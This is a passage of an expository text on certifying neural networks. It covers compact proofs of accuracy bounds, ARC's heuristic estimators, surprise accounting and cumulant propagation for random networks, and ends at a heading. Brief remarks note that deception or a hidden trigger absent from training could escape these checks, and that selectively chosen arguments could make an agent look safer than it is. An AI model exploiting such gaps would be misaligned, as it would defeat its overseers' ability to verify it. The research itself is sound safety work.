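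The strategies also worked on longer inputs, in tests on another 604 models. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

These bounds are still far too loose for a safety certificate. For inputs of four numbers, the cubic proof shows only that the failure rate is at most 4.7 per cent, while the true rate is 0.08 per cent, nearly sixty times lower. A developer who wanted to establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ would learn almost nothing from such a bound.

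### Why unexplained errors compound

The looseness comes mainly from parts of the network that look like noise. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Each matrix contains one or two strong patterns, which the proof can handle exactly, and a remainder with no visible structure. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the combined remainders changed the difference between any two scores for the same final number by less than 1.85. But establishing this figure directly requires multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid.

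Calculations that needed less compute gave much larger bounds. Multiplying the greatest factors by which each remainder can stretch a vector gave 43. A method whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97, and one based on the overall size of the matrices gave 2,732. These bounds are all valid, but they are large because they allow for the worst case, in which each matrix amplifies exactly the error left by the one before. The real remainders mostly cancel, but nobody had a short argument for why.

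Depth makes this worse. If each layer's bound were too large by a factor of two and the factors multiplied, the final bound for thirty layers would be about a billion times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability alone would not solve the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

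### Proofs for modular addition and group operations

The networks in that study had no MLP, the component that usually contains a transformer's ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that have an MLP and compute the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they established what it does only by running it on every input.

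Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a frequency k, the neurons approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side peaks when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, with a width and height that depend on its weights. The curve's slope has a known bound, so the widths of the rectangles bound how far their sum can be from the true integral. This gives a useful bound on the MLP's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without running it on all 59² pairs of inputs. The unexplained differences between neurons matter less because they are all errors in one integral. The result covers only how well the MLP carries out this step and doesn't bound how often the whole network is right.

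*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of whole networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier uses an explanation of the network to build an idealised version, symmetrical enough that a single run determines its accuracy on every input. It then bounds the difference between the real and idealised networks' outputs. The verifier counts an input as correct only if the idealised network scores the right answer above every other by more than this bound.

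Across 100 trained networks, the average accuracy proved was 50.4 per cent, with about half the networks getting a bound near 100 per cent and the others getting zero. Among the 55 per cent that fitted the explanation on inspection, the average was 91.7 per cent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Other researchers' earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero every time, although experiments that altered the networks' internals had revealed no problems with it. Wu and colleagues caution that a zero bound does not disprove an explanation, since the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

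*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, but producing a proof for each new network still takes a lot of human work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores a more general approach using sparse crosscoders, which describe a network's internal signals as combinations of a few features. A single procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would apply to any model that has a crosscoder. The paper shows how interactions between features enter such a proof, but leaves constructing a formal proof for part of one example to future research.

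### The case for insisting on proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that systems whose failures could be catastrophic need formal guarantees, because tests alone cannot give strong enough assurance. They want a developer to supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a certificate, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification within that world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on a similar design in its Safeguarded AI programme.

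People can also check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that a powerful AI could search for a proof and a simple program could check it. The verifier for group operations has this property on a small scale, since a false explanation can make its bound useless but can never push the bound above the true accuracy. A heuristic estimate lacks this protection, so an explanation that leaves out an important detail can make an agent look safer than it is.

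One objection to strict proofs is that they must bound even incidental interactions between parts of a network. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects rough curves and passes the result to another that detects them more precisely. Any proof about the second neuron must also show that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal. Researchers who study such networks normally assume there is none until someone finds one.

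Proving the absence of structure is hard even in pure mathematics. The digits of π appear to occur equally often, as we would predict by treating them as random, but nobody has proved that they do. ARC expects many facts of this kind to hold for large networks. As a test, it commissioned a heuristic estimate for the networks that find the largest number. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

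This shows that an estimate can be more accurate than a proof on one very small network. It does not rule out useful proofs about large networks, and Gross and colleagues leave that question open. Supporters of proof can also check each proposed action against the world model instead of explaining everything inside the agent, or train a controller together with its proof. Checking actions avoids the noise in the weights, but someone must then write a world model that includes every important way an action could cause harm. Nobody knows how to do this for an agent that advises people or writes software.

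Designers could also limit how input features interact. Refaeli and colleagues study models that add up separate contributions from each feature. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees such a model's answer takes a number of verification queries that grows in proportion to the number of features. Allowing even small groups of features to interact makes that number exponential in the worst case, under standard assumptions. But forbidding interactions can make a model less accurate.

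### When to choose a proof

A proof is the better choice when the network is small, the inputs are few and bounded, and a formula can express the failure. A collision-avoidance network fits because engineers can state the range of each sensor reading and which manoeuvres are unsafe. A small component of a larger agent, such as a controller that limits the force of a robot arm, may fit too. If an attacker can choose the inputs, a proof that covers all of them is much more valuable than a low average failure rate.

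Strict bounds also matter when a developer multiplies a failure rate by a large factor to allow for changes in use, because any error in a heuristic estimate grows by the same factor.

If a verifier runs out of time or returns a bound of zero, the proof attempt has failed, but the network may still be safe. The developer can split the inputs further, look for a better explanation of the network, or replace it with a simpler one that is easier to verify. None of these is likely to be enough for a large language agent at present, so the developer must rely on estimates that depend on assumptions about the parts nobody has explained.

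## Heuristic arguments: estimates that can be revised

Mathematicians and physicists have long used informal heuristic arguments when they have no proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a program could make such arguments by following fixed rules.

### The presumption of independence

The most common assumption is that two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this the *presumption of independence*. If nobody knows how X and Y are related, the default estimate for the mean of their product is

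E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

Their first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so the argument predicts infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved this.

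New observations can change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30 per cent. Other observations can show that an estimate is completely wrong. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. Without this observation, the same argument predicts infinitely many such pairs with a probability of 1. That probability was calculated by assuming independence, so it did not account for the possibility that the assumption was wrong.

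Fermat's last theorem shows how revisions can move an estimate in either direction. The theorem, now proved, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, treating fourth powers as randomly scattered gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Checking the case a = 6 finds no solution and lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent. Multiplying any solution by a constant gives another solution, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7 per cent, and allowing for their remainders when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. All four corrections are legitimate, but the last two move the estimate away from the true answer, which is zero.

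For n = 3, the method at first wrongly predicts that a solution almost certainly exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. There are none. The prediction fails because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one. Further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0, whereas no later discovery can overturn a correct proof.

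Christiano and colleagues believe that such drastic reversals are unusual. They sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. However, they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing, and they warn readers not to take the figure too seriously.

### Heuristic estimators

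A *heuristic estimator* is a program G that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a best estimate G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It does not search for arguments, so its estimate can only be as good as the arguments someone supplies.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is then 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the true sum. The first proof was valid, but it moved the estimate further from 78.

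Unlike a proof verifier, a heuristic estimator always returns a number, so it has to combine arguments that point in different directions. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It estimates a constant as the constant itself.
- It is linear, so its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- It respects proofs. Once it has a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X is never negative.
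- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

Simple estimators tend to lack at least one of these properties. For example, one estimator uses only proven bounds and returns the midpoint between them. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the products add up to 1. Their estimates add up to 2, so the estimator is not linear. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

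### A worked example with three ReLU neurons

The following example is worked out here for illustration, and applies the same ideas to a very small network. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, which means that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,
h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂),
y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂),

and the task is to estimate the mean of y without running the network on samples.

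Both z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians. The ReLU of a standard Gaussian has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Its mean square is 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.

The simplest estimate treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. Their difference then has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, which gives a standard deviation of 0.8256. If we also treat the difference as Gaussian, the mean of its ReLU is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the estimate is 0.8256 × 0.3989 ≈ 0.329.

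But h₁ and h₂ are not independent, because z₁ and z₂ both contain x₁. Someone could supply this fact as an argument. The size of the connection is the *covariance*, E[h₁h₂] − E[h₁]E[h₂], which is positive when two quantities tend to be large together. The correlation between z₁ and z₂ is 1/√2, which is the cosine of θ = π/4. A standard formula gives

E[h₁h₂] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π) ≈ 0.378.

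Subtracting the product of the means, 0.159, leaves a covariance of about 0.219. The variance of the difference falls by twice that, to about 0.24, and the standard deviation falls to 0.4946. The new estimate is 0.4946 × 0.3989 ≈ 0.197.

This network is small enough to find the exact answer. Let r be the distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin and φ its direction, so that z₁ = r cos φ and z₂ = r cos(φ − π/4). The output is

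- r cos φ, when φ is between −π/2 and −π/4;
- r (cos φ − cos(φ − π/4)), when φ is between −π/4 and π/8;
- 0 in every other direction.

Every direction is equally likely, and the mean of r is √(π/2). Averaging over all directions gives sin(π/8)/√(2π), or about 0.153.

The first estimate was therefore more than twice the true mean, and the second is about 29 per cent too high. The remaining error comes from treating the difference h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian. Both neurons output 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, so the difference is exactly 0 three-eighths of the time, a spike that a Gaussian doesn't have. Higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from a Gaussian, can correct some of this error.

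In a large network, tracking the covariance of every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation. An argument can instead list the pairs that matter, and the estimator can treat the rest as unrelated. Christiano and colleagues found that this saving can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If the estimator has no figure for X and Z and uses 0, its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

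1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A square cannot have a negative mean, so the estimator does not respect proofs. Guessing the missing covariance is a good repair in this case. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, the natural guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. But the same fault occurs with higher-order cumulants, where Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

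### Small dependencies in large calculations

An estimate built from many terms can be wrong by a huge factor even after a good correction. Wu (2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. In a valid 9 × 9 grid, each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box, which makes 27 constraints. A randomly filled grid meets any one of them with probability 9!/9⁹, or about one in a thousand. Treating the constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids in total.

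A better argument starts with grids whose nine boxes are already correct and treats only the 18 rows and columns as independent. This raises the estimate by a factor of several hundred million, to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so the estimate is still too small by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷. The argument leaves out the fact that satisfying one row or column makes the others slightly easier to satisfy.

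Rare events are especially sensitive to this problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, all moving at one metre per second in random directions, and ask how likely most of them are to be on the left after 20 seconds. An exact calculation would have to follow 60 numbers at once, two position and two velocity coordinates for each ball. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to the four numbers for a single ball and gives an estimate extremely close to one half.

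That is a good estimate of the probability, but a poor one of how far the probability differs from one half. This bias towards the left shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t¹⁵ after t seconds, much more slowly than the exponential decay predicted by assuming independence. All 15 balls may start out moving almost straight up and down the table in separate lanes, so that they stay on the left and never collide. After a long time, this unlikely arrangement accounts for most of the bias, and the independence assumption leaves it out. An agent's failure probability may be similarly small, so an estimator that is accurate about typical behaviour can still miss the unlikely case that causes most of the failures.

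### Mechanistic and inductive estimates

The definition of a heuristic estimator allows sampling, since a program that runs a network on random inputs and averages the results also returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish between *deductive* estimates, which are based on reasoning from an object's definition to its behaviour, and *inductive* estimates, which generalise from observed behaviour. A network's loss is usually measured on a finite sample of inputs, a method Wu classes as inductive. ARC now mostly calls deductive estimates *mechanistic*.

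Mike Winer of ARC explains the difference with the Liouville function. The function λ(i) is 1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose someone calculates λ for 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 values of 1 and 480 values of −1, which sum to 40. The sampling estimate of the average is then 40/1,000 = 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers behave like the checked ones.

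A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that 1 and −1 are equally common and that different numbers have unrelated values. Before any checks, it estimates S as 0. Under these assumptions, checking 1,000 of the sum's roughly one billion terms gives no information about the others, so the estimator still estimates each of those as 0. It therefore divides the total of the checked terms, 40, by the number of terms in the whole sum, 2³⁰, and returns about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

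In this case the mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth, because mathematicians have proved that the values of λ average out over long ranges. But if λ had been strongly biased, sampling would have revealed this within a few hundred checks, while the mechanistic estimate would have stayed near zero until someone supplied an argument explaining the bias. Winer accepts that such an estimator could perform terribly. ARC conjectures that a suitable argument would exist in such cases.

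An estimate can use random choices without being inductive. Winer allows the estimator to pick the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others. Christiano and colleagues class even a deterministic program as inductive if it picks its test inputs by a fixed but random-looking rule. The rule against generalising from samples also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't assume they are correlated in general and has to derive the correlation from the weights.

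Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that sampling has an important advantage. If a program returns 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is more convincing evidence that it usually returns 1 than any heuristic argument, because sampling carries no risk of missing a key consideration. But sampling doesn't explain why the program returns 1, and it would work just as well if someone had scrambled the program's code beyond recognition.

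Winer has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and warns that his account will not give readers a complete sense of it. He loosely describes a mechanistic estimator as one that breaks a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire. Analysing one neuron at a time is not enough, because deception would lie in how neurons interact. The pieces have to be simple and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated to one another. Whether a particular algorithm meets this standard is still a matter of judgement.

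### Measuring an explanation by the surprise it leaves

An estimator needs good arguments, so researchers need some way to compare them. Jacob Hilton of ARC describes a method called *surprise accounting*, which measures explanations in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

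An explanation is better when the sum of the two terms is lower. The first term counts the coincidences within the explanation, where something fitted for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour remains given the explanation.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations. All eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, which have seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for every combination.

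| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been false, so each adds one bit.

The first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with two random inputs returns true three-quarters of the time, so each true output now carries only log₂(4/3) bits, or about 0.415.

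The second explanation compares the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, a NOT gate in one half always corresponds to a plain connection in the other. In later layers the two halves match. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern takes 15 more bits to describe. It implies that each signal in the top half tends to be the opposite of its partner in the bottom half, but this tendency halves at each layer. By the final gate the correlation is only −0.125. This raises the chance of a true output from 0.75 to 0.78125, which saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 added.

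The third explanation adds that every AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven more bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top, and one of the two must always be true. Nothing remains to explain, and the total drops to 23 bits.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be. The second explanation can be scored even though it does not prove that the output is always true. For a network that memorises unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a table of those facts, and the table is acceptable under surprise accounting if no other explanation has a lower total. Hilton also suggests stopping the search once the total is no larger than the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, because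 there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. He built the bottom half of the circuit by copying and negating a random top half, so he knew there was no more structure to find.

Deciding which steps of an explanation count as coincidences is harder for large networks. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing explanations for their length, but thought this too crude because some steps are not surprising. Surprise accounting is also limited for certification because it scores how well an explanation accounts for behaviour that someone has observed, such as a low training loss. A trigger that never affects training adds nothing to the surprise of that behaviour, so an explanation could get a good score without mentioning it. This is part of why ARC wants to build the explanation while the network is training, when an algorithm could also record how any such trigger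 entered the weights.

### Choosing arguments selectively

A heuristic estimate depends on which arguments the estimator has received, and Christiano and colleagues expect even an ideal estimator to have this weakness. For example, suppose a sum has 100 terms, of which 50 are 1 and 50 are −1. The true total is 0, and so is the estimate with no arguments. If someone presents proofs of only the 50 positive terms, the estimate becomes 50, even though every proof is correct.

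Inviting arguments from both sides does not solve the problem. Suppose there are 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so the true total is again 0. One debater reveals terms that raise the estimate, and the other reveals terms that lower it. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, because each 2 moves the estimate twice as far as each −1. In a finite sum, the second debater can eventually correct the estimate by revealing the remaining terms. But Christiano and colleagues give an infinite sum with a finite true value whose estimate grows without limit as the debate continues. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but a determined arguer can always push its estimate back to near either end.

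The danger for someone certifying an agent is that the arguments may have been selected to favor a particular result. A developer who wants to release the agent could point out only the structure that makes failure look unlikely. An algorithm that searches for explanations with a low estimated failure rate would introduce the same bias, even if nobody intended it.

One response is to account for how the arguments were chosen. If someone gave the estimator the strongest argument they could find for a high value, the absence of a stronger one is also evidence. But an estimator that receives only the arguments cannot use this information. Christiano and colleagues think the worst cases involve badly behaved quantities, such as sums whose terms nearly cancel. They add that if selective arguments could skew the estimate of any quantity, however well behaved, this would call the whole project into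 question.

### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

The six properties did not lead to a satisfactory estimator, so in 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for another property. They started from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, the estimate should already have been higher.

Probability theory has an exact version of this idea, the law of iterated expectations. If someone's expectations are consistent, their best guess of what they will believe after learning more is what they believe now. The corresponding property for estimators is *iterated estimation*. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set contained in it. Then

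G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. If the estimator is then used to estimate its own output after the second digit, the result should also be 90.5. The second digit is 4, which lowers the estimate to 90, but no one could have predicted the drop from the first argument.

A second property, *error orthogonality*, requires the error in the estimate of Y to have zero correlation, as estimated by the same estimator, with its estimate of any other quantity X from the same arguments or fewer. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

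Both properties require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), without getting better at estimating anything else. The properties are also little help in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

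Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over many problems. Let Y come from some distribution of mathematical expressions, let f(Y) be the estimate, and let X be a *predictor*, which is some easily computed number that carries information about Y. The estimator is *X-accurate* if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator f(Y) = 3c₂ has an average error of 0, but it is not c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁ and the mean of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2c₁ to the estimator removes the error. More generally, an estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its average squared error.

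Unlike iterated estimation, this property can be tested on ordinary problems, and it failed on both problems that Christiano and colleagues studied. The first was to estimate the mean of a product of many correlated Gaussians. They showed that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even with a small and simple set of predictors, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. They conjecture that every other accurate estimator is also impractical to compute.

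The second problem was the *permanent* of a square matrix. This is the sum of the products obtained by multiplying one entry from each row and column, in every possible way. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For this matrix, the presumption of independence gives quick estimates of 10.5 from the row sums, 12 from the column sums and 12.5 from the sum of all entries. A natural way to combine them is to multiply the first two and divide by the third, which gives 10.08.

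This combination is never negative for a matrix of positive numbers, but it isn't accurate in the technical sense. Linear regression produces an accurate combination by adding multiples of the row and column estimates and subtracting a multiple of the third, but the result can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with a single 1 and three 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0, so only the subtracted term remains. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out a sensible estimator in favour of one that can give impossible answers.

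Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. They still think an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they have no satisfactory way to formalise this requirement. Their paper ends by instead treating heuristic arguments as models of how the values inside a neural network are distributed.

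## Estimating a random network's behaviour from its weights

Listing the properties of an ideal heuristic estimator did not produce a usable one, so in 2025 ARC turned to the more practical goal of matching the accuracy of sampling. Much of its work since then has been on networks with random weights.

### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over N random inputs estimates its mean output, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more runs and a more accurate estimate. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation.

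The matching sampling principle concerns a network M with weights θ and two random inputs, c and x. Given c, the estimator G has to predict the average of M(c, x) over x. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π, such that the following conditions hold for every ε:

- G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is at most a constant multiple of the time that sampling takes.
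- Averaged over c, its squared error is no larger than sampling's: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- The length of π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
- G is mechanistic.

This claim is very broad. It covers an architecture that treats θ as a computer program and runs it for up to a million steps, and an estimator for that case would solve all the others. The principle also implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play. But the claim is only that a suitable explanation exists. In ARC's separate version for training runs, an algorithm also has to find it.

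### Why the network receives a random context

ARC's first attempt at the principle did not include c. The average output was then a single number, which the explanation could include. G could copy that number and satisfy the conditions on time, error and length without using any of the network's structure.

The random input c, which ARC calls the *context*, prevents this. Each value of c has its own average output, and the explanation must work for all of them. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many for π to list. ARC reasons that an estimator that captures a network's structure should be able to answer many different questions about it, as long as nobody has chosen them to be especially hard.

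ARC illustrates why the principle might hold with a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The gap is too large to be an accident, so something about the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and π can describe this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case π only has to list the bits that matter, and G can check all 1,024 combinations.

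The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If G can make only 512 checks, it has to treat each of the other 512 combinations as equally likely to come out either way. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that of sampling with 512 runs, a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

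G does not have to verify that π is true. If it did, ARC would allow G to run longer by a factor equal to the length of θ, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice. The principle therefore does not protect against a false explanation, so a developer who relied on it for certification would also have to trust the process that produced π.

For random networks, ARC treats the weights as the context c. There is then nothing for θ to describe, so no explanation is needed. The estimator receives the weights of a newly drawn network and must be accurate on average over such draws.

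### How cumulant propagation works

Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced *cumulant propagation* in 2022, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* adds the details that make it competitive with sampling. The networks have L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to every neuron. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs. Most theory of random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights.

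The algorithm describes the input distribution by its cumulants and works out, layer by layer, how the weights change them, without ever running the network on an input. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance, and all their higher cumulants are 0.

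The algorithm handles multiplication by a weight matrix W without adding any new error. If a layer's values have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the new means are Wμ and the new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ. The third-order cumulants form a three-dimensional array, which the algorithm multiplies by W along each dimension, and it treats higher orders the same way.

The activation function is harder, because it bends the distribution out of shape. The algorithm rewrites the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian, so cutting the sum short gives the best possible approximation of its degree. For ReLU, the expansion begins

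ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The algorithm gives each neuron its own expansion, adjusted to the neuron's estimated mean and variance. A formula then gives the cumulants after the activation in terms of the cumulants before the activation and the expansion's coefficients. The formula has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm keeps only the most important ones.

The algorithm also discards nearly all cumulants above some order K. With K = 1 it tracks only the means, with K = 2 it adds the covariances, and with K = 3 it adds the third-order cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

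A wide ReLU network with K = 1 illustrates how to estimate behaviour from weights alone. Each first-layer neuron has mean 0 and variance close to 2 before the activation, and mean 0.564 and variance 0.682 after it. A second-layer neuron's mean before the activation is 0.564 times the sum of its incoming weights, which differs from neuron to neuron. For a typical neuron with a positive sum, the mean is about 0.80 before the activation and 0.97 after it. For one with an equally large negative sum, the mean is about −0.80 before and 0.17 after. The algorithm carries these differences through each later layer.

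### Two corrections that the method needs

In this basic form, the algorithm's error does not shrink as the network gets wider. The problem comes from cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself.

Take two Gaussian neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. After ReLU, their covariance is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

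In a random network of width n, the correlation between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n. At width 256 this is about 1/16, so the second term is only 2 per cent of the first, and dropping it introduces little error. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this error carries into the next layer.

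The first correction expands powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. To find a variance, the algorithm needs the mean of ReLU(z)², which it can calculate directly instead of adding up the series above. With K = 2, this gives the exact variance of each neuron for a Gaussian input, and the algorithm uses the approximation only for pairs of different neurons. For larger K, it treats higher powers the same way.

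When K is odd, the algorithm makes a second correction by also tracking a single number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. With K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances of a layer's n neurons. Each variance contributes to the next layer in proportion to 1/n, but there are n of them, so their total effect matters however wide the network is. Without this correction, the algorithm would assume a variance of 1 before every activation.

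ARC's researchers tested both corrections on networks with four hidden layers. The corrections made the mean squared error fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ at large widths, so doubling the width with K = 2 cut the error to about a quarter. Without them, the error stayed roughly constant as the width grew.

### A factor of n faster than sampling

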